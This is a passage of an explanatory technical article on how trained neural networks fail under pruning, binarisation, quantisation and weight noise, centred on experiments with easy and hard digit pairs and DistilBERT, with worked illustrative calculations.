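# Sharp performance transitions in trained neural networks under pruning, binarisation and noise

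## Damaging a trained network and measuring how it fails

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. After training, researchers can delete some weights, round others or add random noise, and then measure how well the network still performs. Such a change is called a post-hoc perturbation. Engineers make these changes to save memory and computing time, and psychologists have made them to imitate brain injury. More recently, several groups, including physicists, have made them to study the failure itself. In these experiments, performance often holds steady over a long range of damage and then drops within a narrow one. In a few cases it recovers with further damage.

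### A small digit classifier

A network that reads handwritten digits can illustrate the terms. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. The example network has ten outputs, one per digit, and a single "hidden" layer of 64 neurons between the image and the outputs. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) used the same hidden layer to tell apart two digits at a time.

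The image enters as a list of 784 brightness values. Each hidden neuron multiplies every value by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The layer is therefore a table of weights with 64 rows, one per neuron, and 784 columns, one per pixel: 50,176 weights in all. In symbols,

$$h = \phi(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the image, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the biases and $h$ the list of 64 activations. An activation is the output of a neuron for a given input. The function $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$: it leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero, so that a neuron with a negative sum contributes nothing for that image.

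The second layer, a table of 10 rows and 64 columns, combines the activations into ten scores $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the digit with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the images, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct digit.

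Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images not used in training, usually 10,000 of them for MNIST. Its lower limit is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally frequent digits and 50% for two. A network that gives each of ten digits the same probability has a loss of $\log 10$, about 2.3, but the loss has no upper limit and is higher still for a network that is confidently wrong.

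Accuracy and loss can respond quite differently to the same damage. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, rely mainly on the loss, because accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the network gives it a probability of 99% or 51%. If damage to a classifier for two digits lowers the probability of the correct digit from 99% to 51% on one image, accuracy does not change, but the loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.67. A further drop of two percentage points makes the answer wrong but raises the loss only to 0.71. If many images reach that point at about the same level of damage, accuracy falls steeply while the loss rises gradually.

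### Six kinds of damage

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Researchers often represent it as a mask of zeros and ones, and multiply each weight by its entry in the mask. Sparsity is the fraction of the original weights removed. Random pruning removes the same fraction regardless of the weights' size, and serves mostly as a comparison. Binarisation replaces every remaining weight with its sign, +1 or −1. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and $n$ bits allow at most $2^n$ distinct values. *Deep Compression* (2015), for instance, reduces the number of bits per connection from 32 to 5, which allows at most 32 distinct values.

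We can see what these do using five weights from the row of one hidden neuron. If the five pixels they multiply are fully bright (value 1), the other pixels are black (value 0) and the bias is zero, the weighted sum is the sum of the five weights.

| Change | The five weights afterwards | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, −0.50, 0.30, −0.10, −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Magnitude pruning, 40% sparsity | 0.80, −0.50, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
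| Random pruning, 40% sparsity (one draw) | 0, −0.50, 0, −0.10, −0.05 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Binarisation | +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Quantisation to 2 bits (−0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.80, −0.40, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Magnitude pruning changes the sum by 0.15, the smallest change that removing any two of these weights can produce. The effect of random pruning depends on which pair is removed: of the ten possible pairs, three silence the neuron and two more than double its activation. Binarisation silences the neuron without removing any weights, because it erases the differences in size. The first weight was sixteen times as large as the last, but binarisation gives them the same magnitude, and the two small negative weights then outweigh the other three. If magnitude pruning comes before binarisation, the row becomes +1, −1, +1, 0, 0 and the neuron is active again. Two-bit quantisation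 does less damage in this case because one of its four values is zero and the small weights are rounded to it. A different choice of four values could have distorted them more.

In a real network, magnitude pruning ranks weights by size across a whole layer or across all layers together. The damage is measured by the effect on accuracy, and errors in thousands of rows may cancel or add up. Size is still a useful guide to which weights to remove. When Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, pruned MobileNet, a small image classifier, random pruning ruined its accuracy, while methods that needed far more computation to choose weights beat magnitude pruning by at most 2%.

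Weight noise, the fifth kind of damage, adds a random number to every weight. Jankowski and colleagues draw it uniformly between $-a$ and $a$ and raise $a$ step by step. With $a = 0.2$, noise can reverse the sign of the last two weights in the row above, but not the first three. The sixth kind switches off neurons by setting their activations to zero. This has the same effect as deleting all of a neuron's outgoing weights, and each hidden neuron in the digit classifier has ten. Pan and colleagues switch off each hidden neuron independently with a fixed probability, and choose again every time they run the network.

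The effect of damage can depend on both how a network is damaged and the statistics of its training patterns. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, surveyed psychological models and found that earlier work had mostly assumed different kinds of damage were interchangeable. They then damaged two of the models in several ways. In a model of routine actions, cutting connections, removing neurons and adding noise to weights or activations all had equivalent effects, but shrinking every weight by a common factor had a different effect. In a model of word meaning, weight noise impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while cutting connections impaired naming in general. When the word-meaning model was trained on a different set of patterns, cutting connections did more harm to the naming of artefacts.

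Later work on other networks also suggests that a network can be called robust only against a named kind of damage. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) describes a memory network that tolerates quantisation but is sensitive to magnitude pruning. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) compares networks from two training methods. Networks from one method are slightly more robust to weight noise, while those from the other are slightly more robust to weight shuffling on three of four datasets. Guest and colleagues add that a single trial of random damage means little, so researchers have to repeat the damage at each level and average the results.

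### From graceful degradation to pruning

Researchers in the 1980s had reason to expect damaged neural networks to fail gradually. In many of the networks they studied, each memory was spread over many connections, and each connection contributed to many memories. Losing a few connections should therefore weaken every answer slightly without destroying any. They called this graceful degradation, and it was one reason neural networks were attractive as models of the brain, which also survives the loss of cells.

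Pruning grew out of a more practical wish, for smaller networks. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted parameters from a network with 2,578 of them that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They wanted to remove first whatever would raise the training error least, and estimated that rise, the saliency of a parameter, as

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2 .$$

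Here $u_k$ is the parameter's value and $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error, which measures how sharply the error curves upward when that parameter alone changes. Magnitude pruning ignores $h_{kk}$. It can go wrong because a small weight may matter more than a large one if the error curves more sharply along it. In this network, deletion by saliency raised the error much less than deletion by magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot.

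Le Cun and colleagues also predicted the total damage from pruning by adding up the saliencies of the deleted parameters. The prediction held for about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network, after which the actual error was higher than predicted. The sum treats each deletion as if it were the only one, but at higher sparsity, interactions between deletions and the larger size of the deleted weights increased the error further.

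Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between pairs of weights and argued that both older methods often removed the wrong weights. But their method requires heavy computation, and magnitude pruning came back into use with the large networks of the 2010s. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used it to cut a digit classifier from 267,000 weights to 22,000, while its error went from 1.64% to 1.59%. They also cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without loss of accuracy. Some recent methods remove weights gradually during training, so they no longer damage a finished network. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports that one such method kept good accuracy in the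 same type of digit network with 2% of its connections left.

### Damage with and without retraining

Most of those figures depend on a step after the deletion. Han and colleagues trained the network, pruned it, and then retrained it, training the surviving weights further while the deleted ones stayed at zero. Without retraining, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when about a third of the connections were left. Retraining delayed the fall until about a tenth were left. It also helped the old digit network, keeping performance almost the same with 60% of the parameters deleted, whereas the error was higher without retraining.

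One network therefore has at least two breaking points, one without retraining and one after it. An experimenter who wants to know what training left in the weights needs the curve without retraining, which measures how much the trained weights can lose and still do what they did. The curve after retraining measures whether the remaining connections can be retrained to do the task, perhaps with quite different values, and is more informative about how small a working network can be.

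Retraining can follow a single round of pruning or be repeated after each of many smaller rounds. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found that the single round worked better at low sparsity and many rounds worked better at high sparsity. They call the single round of pruning and retraining "one-shot pruning". Saikumar and Varghese use the same term for pruning without retraining, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a network was retrained.

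Recent studies of abrupt failure differ in whether they retrain the network after damaging it. Jankowski and colleagues never retrain, and neither do Pan and colleagues after they switch neurons off in the trained network. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, retrain after every pruning step because, they argue, performance otherwise degrades rapidly and hides the behaviour they are looking for. The sparsities at which networks fail therefore cannot be compared directly across these studies.

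### Sharp transitions and phase transitions

A sharp transition is a large change in performance over a narrow range of damage. The term describes only the shape of a curve, not its cause. In physics, a phase transition is a change between two regimes that becomes truly abrupt, or at least singular, as the system grows without limit. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. For example, Jankowski and colleagues call the same curve a "sharp phase-transition" in one place and a "sharp performance transition" in another.

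A magnet that loses its magnetism when heated is the textbook example of a phase transition. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. Magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two regimes, because it is zero in one and nonzero in the other. For a pruned network, Pesce and colleagues use the fraction of connections left as the control parameter and accuracy as an order parameter, together with a measure of how evenly the network's answers are spread over the ten classes.

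The curve is smooth in any finite system, so steepness alone is only weak evidence of a phase transition. The change could also be a crossover, which stays gradual however large the system becomes. Experimenters usually distinguish the two with finite-size scaling. They measure the curve in systems of several sizes, rescale each curve by a set rule that depends on size, and check whether the curves coincide near the suspected transition point. For a magnet, size means the number of atoms. The choice is less obvious for a neural network. It could be the number of neurons or layers, but Pan and colleagues use the number of training images.

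## Pruning and binarising networks trained on easy and hard digit pairs

Jankowski and colleagues trained networks almost identical to the small digit classifier described above, some on an easy task and others on a hard one, and then damaged all of them in the same ways. Binarisation reduced a hard-task network from almost perfect accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level. But most of the lost accuracy returned abruptly once they pruned enough of the smallest weights before binarising. The easy-task networks lost much less accuracy to binarisation and had no such jump. The paper dates from August 2025, and Jankowski, its first author, lists it in his CV among preprints and papers under review.

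### Choosing an easy and a hard pair

Each network had to tell two classes of image apart. The group chose the classes using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. SSIM equals 1 for identical images, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance. The group intended the two classes furthest apart as the easy task and the two closest together as the hard one. They did this for the digits of MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of the same size and format with ten kinds of clothing instead of digits.

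| Dataset | Task | Classes | Distance between the classes | Distance within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easy | 0 and 7 | 0.87 | 0.75 and 0.66 |
| MNIST | Hard | 7 and 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Easy | Dress and pullover | 0.97 | 0.76 and 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hard | Dress and trousers | 0.74 | 0.76 and 0.59 |

The choice of dress and pullover, whose distance is 0.97, does not quite follow the rule, because nine other pairs, including trousers and pullover, reach 0.99 in the group's heatmap of distances. Dress and trousers do have the smallest distance of all 45 pairs, at 0.74, so they are the right choice for the hard task. The two distances are far enough apart for the comparison to work.

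SSIM measures how alike two images look, which is only a rough guide to how hard they are to classify. By this measure, two dresses differ slightly more from each other than a dress differs from a pair of trousers. Among all pairs of digits, undamaged networks were least accurate on 4 and 9 (98.14%), although those digits are less alike by SSIM than 7 and 9. The "hard" digit task is also not very hard for an undamaged network. The networks trained on the easy and hard tasks behave very differently after damage, but beforehand their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, with 99.70% on 0 and 7 and 98.70% on 7 and 9. This means about 6 mistakes in 2,000 test images on the easy task and about 26 on the hard one.

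### What the group did to each network

Each network had 64 hidden neurons, like the example classifier. The group trained each network for at most ten passes through the training images and stopped where accuracy on the test images was highest. Using the test images to choose the stopping point slightly inflates the networks' measured accuracy before damage, but this effect is trivial compared with a fall to 50%.

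The group trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starting weights and plotted the median accuracy at each level of damage. A median curve cannot rise faster than the steepest individual curve, so a steep rise in the median means that individual networks also recover steeply. Averaging the curves could have smoothed out these steep rises if the networks recovered at different sparsities. The group repeated the experiments with 32 and with 128 hidden neurons, training 20 networks of each kind, and later tried two other activation functions on Fashion-MNIST.

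At each sparsity they removed the smallest weights, measured the accuracy, replaced every surviving weight with its sign and measured again, all without retraining. Pruning has to come first because it selects weights by magnitude, and binarisation gives them all the same magnitude. After both steps, each weight is −1, 0 or +1. The curve for binarised networks therefore starts with two-valued weights at zero sparsity and continues with three-valued weights.

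### The recovery

Without binarisation, both kinds of network eventually lost accuracy as pruning continued, but the hard-task networks lost it much sooner. An easy-task network could still separate 0 from 7 after many of its small weights were removed.

Binarisation widened the gap between the easy-task and hard-task networks. When every weight became +1 or −1, the easy-task networks lost only a little accuracy, while the hard-task networks lost almost 50 percentage points. Some pruning beforehand could raise the accuracy of the binarised easy-task networks. As sparsity increased, the binarised hard-task networks stayed near chance at first and then recovered abruptly. At some sparsities they were more accurate than the same pruned networks with full-precision weights. Jankowski and colleagues found similar behaviour on Fashion-MNIST.

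On the hard task, the binarised network overtakes the unbinarised one when the two are compared at equal sparsity. Pruning has already reduced the unbinarised network's accuracy by then, so the binarised network can overtake it without matching the intact network. The result is still strange, because binarisation discards information about the weights yet recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning at those sparsities.

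The spread of the weights cannot account for the difference between the easy and hard tasks. A network with a wider spread could lose more when binarisation removes the weights' sizes, so the group checked the standard deviation of the weights in every network. On MNIST it was roughly 0.05 to 0.07, and smaller for the easy task. On Fashion-MNIST it was roughly 0.07 to 0.09, and larger for the easy task. Despite this reversal, the damage curves were similar on both datasets.

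### Why removing small weights first should help

Binarisation distorts small weights the most, because it makes them as large as all the others. The sign of a very small weight may also be close to arbitrary, since slightly different training could have reversed it. The group similarly suggests that noisy signs among the small weights do harm once binarisation gives those weights as much influence as the large ones. Pruning removes the small weights first.

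We can estimate the size of this effect with an idealised neuron. Let $w$ be the list of its $N$ weights and $s$ the list of their signs. The cosine between the two lists is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common:

$$\cos(w,s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}=\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{N}} .$$

The second form follows because a weight multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, and each of the $N$ signs squares to 1. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and their root mean square is $\sigma$, so the cosine is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

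Now remove every weight smaller in size than $t\sigma$ before taking signs, and let $p$ be the fraction removed. The cosine between the original weights and the remaining signs becomes

$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{1-p}} .$$

The numerator falls slowly at first, because small weights add little to the sum of absolute values. The denominator falls faster, because each removed weight takes away a +1 or −1. The cosine therefore rises to about 0.90 when $t$ is about 0.61, where 46% of the weights are gone. After that, the remaining weights are large enough that pruning them lowers the cosine.

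| Sparsity | Cosine with the original weights, pruned only | Cosine with the original weights, pruned and binarised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 46% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.65 |

If the pixels were independent, with zero mean and equal variance, the cosine would equal the correlation between the neuron's weighted sums before and after the change. At a cosine of 0.80, about 36% of the variance in the binarised neuron's sum would be uncorrelated with the original sum. Removing nearly half of the weights as well, which gives a cosine of 0.90, would reduce that share to 19%.

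This gain depends on the order of removal. If we remove 46% of the Gaussian weights at random and binarise the rest, the cosine is 0.59, and if we remove the largest 46% it is 0.26. Neither procedure ever raises the cosine above its starting value of 0.80. This is a good reason to compare pruning orders in real networks, and the group later added random and largest-first pruning as controls.

The calculation is only an illustration, because trained weights need not be Gaussian, neighbouring pixels vary together, and a network has more than one neuron. Even for the idealised neuron, it explains only why pruning before binarisation should help. The cosine changes smoothly with sparsity and is the same for every task. The calculation also cannot explain how a binarised network comes to outperform the unbinarised one. Among all lists with zeros in the same places, the surviving weights have the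 highest cosine with the original list, so replacing them with their signs cannot increase it.

### How a gradual change could produce a jump

Accuracy can change abruptly even when the network's scores change gradually, if many images cross the threshold between two answers together. This may matter more for similar classes. Most of the ink in a 7 is also present in many 9s, so the shared pixels can add a lot to both scores, and the answer depends on the few pixels that differ.

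A made-up example with one neuron and nine pixels can reproduce the pattern. Digits A and B share five bright pixels, with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.20. Digit A has two more bright pixels, each with a weight of 0.09, and digit B has two others, each with a weight of −0.09. The neuron outputs A if the sum of the weights on the bright pixels is positive and B if it is negative.

| Small weights removed | Sum for A and for B, not binarised | Correct | Sum for A and for B, binarised | Correct |
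|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 and −0.18 | Both | 5 and 1 | A only |
| Two | 0.08 and −0.28 | Both | 3 and −1 | Both |
| All four | −0.02 and −0.38 | B only | 1 and −3 | Both |

In the original neuron, the five shared weights cancel, so the other pixels determine the output. Binarisation gives all five weights the same magnitude, so the four small positive weights and one larger negative weight now add up to +3. This makes the neuron's total sum positive for both A and B, so it always outputs A and has 50% accuracy on equal numbers of each. Removing two of the small weights lowers the shared contribution to +1, which makes the total for B negative and raises accuracy to 100%.

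The last row also shows the binarised network overtaking the unbinarised one. Pruning has removed everything that balanced the weight of −0.20, so without binarisation this weight makes both sums negative. Binarisation reduces it to the same size as the others, and the two pixels that belong to A can outweigh it again. The signs still match the original weights less closely than the pruned weights do, with a cosine of 0.87 compared with 0.94, but they give better answers. This is possible because the cosine treats all errors alike, while the answers depend mainly on the error in the shared part.

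If each digit had four pixels of its own instead of two, with the same weights of 0.09 and −0.09, the neuron would answer correctly in every row, with or without binarisation. The example therefore also reproduces the difference between the easy and the hard task. We chose the numbers to make this happen. They show that a shift in the shared part of the score is enough to produce all of these effects, but they are not evidence that it does so in a trained network of 64 neurons.

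An experimenter could test this idea by looking at the wrong answers. A network with 50% accuracy may be guessing, or it may be giving every image the same answer. If the binarised hard-task networks label almost every image a 7, or almost every image a 9, moving the threshold between the two scores should restore much of their accuracy without changing any weights. If their answers are spread across both digits, the damage is something other than a shifted threshold.

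### Keeping only the strongest patterns

The group later restored the performance of the binarised hard-task network in a different way. A table of weights can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each combining one list of pixel weights with one list of strengths for the neurons. The singular value decomposition finds these patterns and orders them by size, called the singular value. The hidden layer has at most 64 of them. The group kept only the largest $k$ patterns in each layer and lowered $k$ step by step to 1.

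The easy-task network needed only two patterns to stay accurate, while the hard-task network needed more. Storing two patterns of the hidden layer takes 1,698 numbers, about 3% of the original 50,176. Once binarised, however, the hard-task network was more accurate with two or three patterns than with a larger number. The binarised easy-task network gradually lost accuracy as patterns were removed, although magnitude pruning had slightly improved its accuracy.

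The peak at two or three patterns suggests that the recovery doesn't depend on deleting individual weights. The group interprets it as broad redundancy in what the network has learned, with the useful information concentrated in a few strong patterns and the intermediate ones becoming harmful after binarisation. If binarisation follows the truncation, as it follows magnitude pruning, the network still has almost no zeros and every small weight still counts as much as a large one, but each weight's sign now depends only on the strongest patterns. This fits the idea that unreliable signs cause the damage, and that a network can recover if they are either removed or corrected. In the easy-task network, though, the two remedies had opposite effects, so they are not interchangeable.

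### Scale and biases

Binarisation also makes the weights much larger. Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is typical for the MNIST networks, have an average absolute value of about 0.048, so replacing them with +1 and −1 makes them about twenty times as large on average. Jankowski and colleagues describe binarisation as a change to the weights and do not mention the biases. If the biases keep their trained values, they become small relative to the weighted inputs.

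For a ReLU neuron we can write this exactly. Let $\alpha$ be the average size of the original weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so

$$\phi(s\cdot x+b)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\phi(\alpha\, s\cdot x+\alpha b).$$

Inside the right-hand function, the weights have their original average size and the bias is $\alpha b$. Apart from the common factor $1/\alpha$, the binarised neuron therefore behaves as though its weights had kept their scale and its bias had shrunk to about 5% of its trained value. The common factor is harmless by itself because it scales all activations in the layer equally and preserves the order of the final scores. Shrinking the biases could do harm, because a neuron whose negative bias kept it inactive for most images may now activate for many of them.

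Pruning removes the smallest weights first, so it raises the average size of those that survive. In the Gaussian illustration, the average grows from 0.048 to 0.073 at 46% sparsity and to 0.12 at 90%. The effective bias grows with it, from 5% of its trained value to 7% and then 12%. This change is slow and leaves most of the bias missing. The shrunken biases may well contribute to the collapse, but they are a poor explanation for the abrupt recovery unless many neurons are very close to a threshold.

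Differences of scale between neurons are another possible cause. Suppose the weights of one neuron have an average size of 0.02 and those of another 0.10. Binarisation multiplies the first average by 50 and the second by 10, so the first neuron becomes five times as influential relative to the second as it was after training. Magnitude pruning that ranks weights across the whole layer, however, removes most of the first neuron's weights early, which reduces its influence.

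When the group shuffled the sizes of the weights among weights of the same sign, which preserves the layer's overall scale, pruning still produced an abrupt recovery in the hard-task network. The recovery therefore does not require an enlarged layer with shrunken biases. To measure how much this change in scale contributes, an experimenter could multiply the signs by the average weight size of each layer, or of each neuron, and repeat the binarisation.

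The group also tried two other activation functions on Fashion-MNIST, tanh and the hard sigmoid. With these, a common scale factor does not cancel, because both functions level off for large inputs. Binarising the weights makes the weighted sums about ten times larger, which pushes many neurons to one limit or the other, so their outputs become nearly binary too.

### Damaging one layer of a language model

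Jankowski and colleagues also pruned and binarised DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT has about 65 million parameters, and they used a copy already trained to find and label names in text. They damaged one of six layers at a time: two in the first of the model's six processing blocks, two in the last, the layer that encodes each word's position, and the final classifier. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms.

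Binarising an early layer did far more damage than binarising a late one. As an early layer became sparser, the predictions of its binarised version became almost random, while the last layers kept a high F1 score even after extreme pruning and binarisation. However, the group reports that removing the smallest weights could improve the early layers, as it had improved the digit networks. Pruning without binarisation did less damage. Removing up to 40% of the weights in the position layer left the activations of all the examined layers almost unchanged.

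The group suggests that late layers could be binarised when the model is in use, to save memory and computation. The experiment supports this for one layer at a time. Errors from several binarised layers could add up, and the experiment did not test that.

The difference between early and late layers may also have more than one cause. The group says a likely reason is that damage near the input passes through every later layer. Scale may again play a part. DistilBERT adds the position values to the values that represent the word itself, so without rescaling, position values of +1 and −1 could outweigh the word values. In the final classifier, a common factor multiplies the scores of all labels, so the highest score stays highest, apart from the effect of the biases. A late layer may therefore tolerate binarisation partly because of where it sits in the model. Because the task was the same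 throughout, these results do not show whether a harder language task would make the model more fragile.

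## Noise, flipped signs and shuffled weights in the same networks

Pruning restored most of the accuracy that the hard-task networks had lost through binarisation. Jankowski and colleagues also damaged the same digit and clothing networks without removing weights. They added noise, reversed signs and moved weights to new positions, again without retraining. Some of this damage also improved the binarised networks, even when it reversed many of the trained signs. This is hard to reconcile with the group's conclusion that a network's signs matter more than the sizes of its weights.

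### Noise before binarisation

The group added a random number between $-a$ and $a$ to every weight and measured the accuracy, then binarised the noisy network and measured it again. Without binarisation, noise only lowered accuracy, and the hard-task networks were much more fragile than the easy-task ones. With binarisation, moderate noise could raise the accuracy of both.

The best noise level was close to the standard deviation of the weights. Much weaker noise made no difference, and much stronger noise reduced accuracy almost to chance. Uniform noise of half-width $a$ has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, so in an MNIST network whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.06, the noise matches the weights when $a$ is about 0.10.

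Jankowski and colleagues compare this to stochastic resonance, an effect in which a system performs best at some nonzero level of noise. McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, trace the term to a 1980 talk by Roberto Benzi, who proposed the mechanism to explain the regular recurrence of ice ages. The term originally applied only to a system with two stable states, driven by a weak periodic signal. Noise occasionally pushes such a system from one state to the other, and at the right strength it does so in time with the signal. Researchers later used the term for almost any benefit of noise, but the benefit always requires a nonlinear system, one whose output is not proportional to its input.

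A binarised network has the nonlinearity, because taking signs is highly nonlinear, but it has no periodic signal and no states to switch between. It more closely resembles dithering, in which engineers add noise to a sound or an image before rounding it. If we print a light grey surface in black and white, every dot comes out white. If we first add noise to the brightness of each dot, some dots come out black, and their share depends on how dark the grey is. McDonnell and Abbott count dithering as stochastic resonance under their broad definition, but not under the original one.

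### Why noise can restore the sizes of weights

The following calculation is our own, not the group's. Take one weight $w$ and add noise $u$, drawn uniformly between $-a$ and $a$. If $w$ is smaller in size than $a$, the sum $w+u$ is positive whenever $u$ lies between $-w$ and $a$. That interval has length $a+w$ out of a total of $2a$, so the sign is +1 with probability $(a+w)/2a$ and −1 with probability $(a-w)/2a$. The average sign is therefore

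$$\mathbb{E}\,[\operatorname{sign}(w+u)] = \frac{a+w}{2a}-\frac{a-w}{2a}=\frac{w}{a}.$$

If $w$ is larger in size than $a$, the noise can never reverse it, and its sign stays as it was.

With $a = 0.10$, a weight of 0.05 becomes +1 in 75% of draws and −1 in 25%, so it averages 0.5. A weight of 0.01 becomes +1 in 55% of draws and −1 in 45%, so it averages 0.1. The averages keep the original 5:1 ratio between the two weights, although both have magnitude 1 in every draw.

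The identity is well known. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) proves it in a few lines for measurements stored as a single bit, and *The Generalized Lasso for Sub-gaussian Measurements with Dithered Quantization* (2018) also covers values beyond the range of the noise. In *BinaryConnect* (2015), Courbariaux, Bengio and David used the same idea to train networks. They set each weight to +1 or −1 at random, with probabilities that match the formula above for $a = 1$, and expected the errors on different weights to roughly cancel.

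Each noisy network has only one random draw per weight, so any averaging has to happen across the many weights that feed a neuron. Averaging works only if the random errors cancel better than the errors they replace. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine between the original weights and the noisy signs is $\frac{\sigma}{a}$ times the fraction of weights with magnitude below $a$. The table shows how this cosine changes with the noise.

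| Noise spread ÷ weight spread | Weights smaller than $a$ | Signs reversed | Cosine with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 27% | 7% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 16% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 92% | 28% | 0.53 |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 38% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 100% | 45% | 0.12 |

Noise only lowers the cosine similarity between the binarised and trained weights. Pruning before binarisation raised it from 0.80 to 0.90, which gave one reason for the recovery, but that reason does not apply to noise. At the noise level where the group saw the best accuracy, more than a quarter of the signs would be wrong and the cosine similarity would be much lower.

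The nine-pixel neuron from the previous section shows how accuracy can rise anyway. Its five shared weights, four of 0.05 and one of −0.20, originally summed to zero. After binarisation they no longer did, and the neuron answered A every time. If we add noise with $a = 0.20$ before binarising, the average signs are 0.25 for each of the four small weights and −1 for the fifth, so they sum to zero again. The neuron's average sum is then 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B, which are the original sums divided by 0.20.

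This helps little with so few pixels, because the random errors have a standard deviation of 2.3. If we replace each pixel with 20 pixels of the same weight, each digit has 140 bright pixels. The average sums become 18 and −18, while the standard deviation of the errors grows only to about 10, so the neuron gets each digit right in about 95% of draws. Without noise, the binarised neuron would still output A for both digits, with sums of 100 and 20.

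Noise can help by replacing errors that all push in one direction with random errors that partly cancel. This also explains why an intermediate noise level works best. If $a$ is small, most weights are larger in magnitude than the noise and keep their sign, so little changes. If $a$ is very large, the average sign $w/a$ is close to zero for every weight, and the random errors are much larger than it.

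An experimenter could test this by binarising the same trained network many times with fresh noise and averaging the weighted sums in each layer. Averaging would shrink the random errors, and accuracy should rise towards that of a network whose weights keep their trained values up to a limit of $a$. If the single best noisy network matched the averaged network, the gain would need another explanation.

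### Reversing and randomising the smallest weights

To find the source of the gain from noise, the group ranked the weights by size, directly reversed the signs of the smallest fraction $q$, and measured accuracy with and without binarisation. In both the easy-task and the hard-task networks, the binarised version was most accurate with some signs reversed.

Jankowski and colleagues suggest that disturbing the small weights suppresses noisy signs. That explanation works for pruning, which removes such signs, but less well for reversal, since a random pattern of signs is just as random when reversed. A gain from reversal suggests that the small weights were pushing the sums in a common direction, so the reversed ones could cancel the rest.

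The nine-pixel neuron's accuracy also peaks at an intermediate number of reversals, as in the real networks, though we don't know whether the cause is the same. Reversing one of its four small shared weights lowers the shared total after binarisation from +3 to +1, and reversing two lowers it to −1. The neuron classifies A and B correctly in both cases. Reversing three lowers the total to −3, and the neuron then classifies every input as B.

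The group also tried multiplying the weights by noise instead of adding it. They multiplied each of the smallest weights, a fraction $r$ of the total, by a random number between $-a$ and $a$.

| Share of weights disturbed | Networks without binarisation | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 30% | Accuracy falls as $a$ grows | Easy task: slight gain, stable even at large $a$ |
| Smallest 70% | Much the same | Hard task: accuracy rises to a broad plateau |
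| Smallest 90% | Accuracy falls rapidly | Accuracy falls rapidly |

We can expect a plateau if binarisation follows the multiplication, as it followed the added noise, because only the sign of the random number then matters. That sign is positive half the time whatever the value of $a$, so every disturbed weight gets a random sign. Raising $a$ therefore changes nothing in a binarised network, although it still enlarges the disturbed weights in an unbinarised one.

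Randomising the signs of its smallest 70% of weights makes the binarised hard-task network more accurate, even though about 35% of all its signs then differ from the learned ones. For Gaussian weights, the cosine with the original weights would fall from 0.80 to 0.47, so this gain, too, is easier to explain as the removal of a common push than as a better match with the trained weights. At 90%, the randomisation also affects weights that the network needs.

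### Seven ways of shuffling the weights

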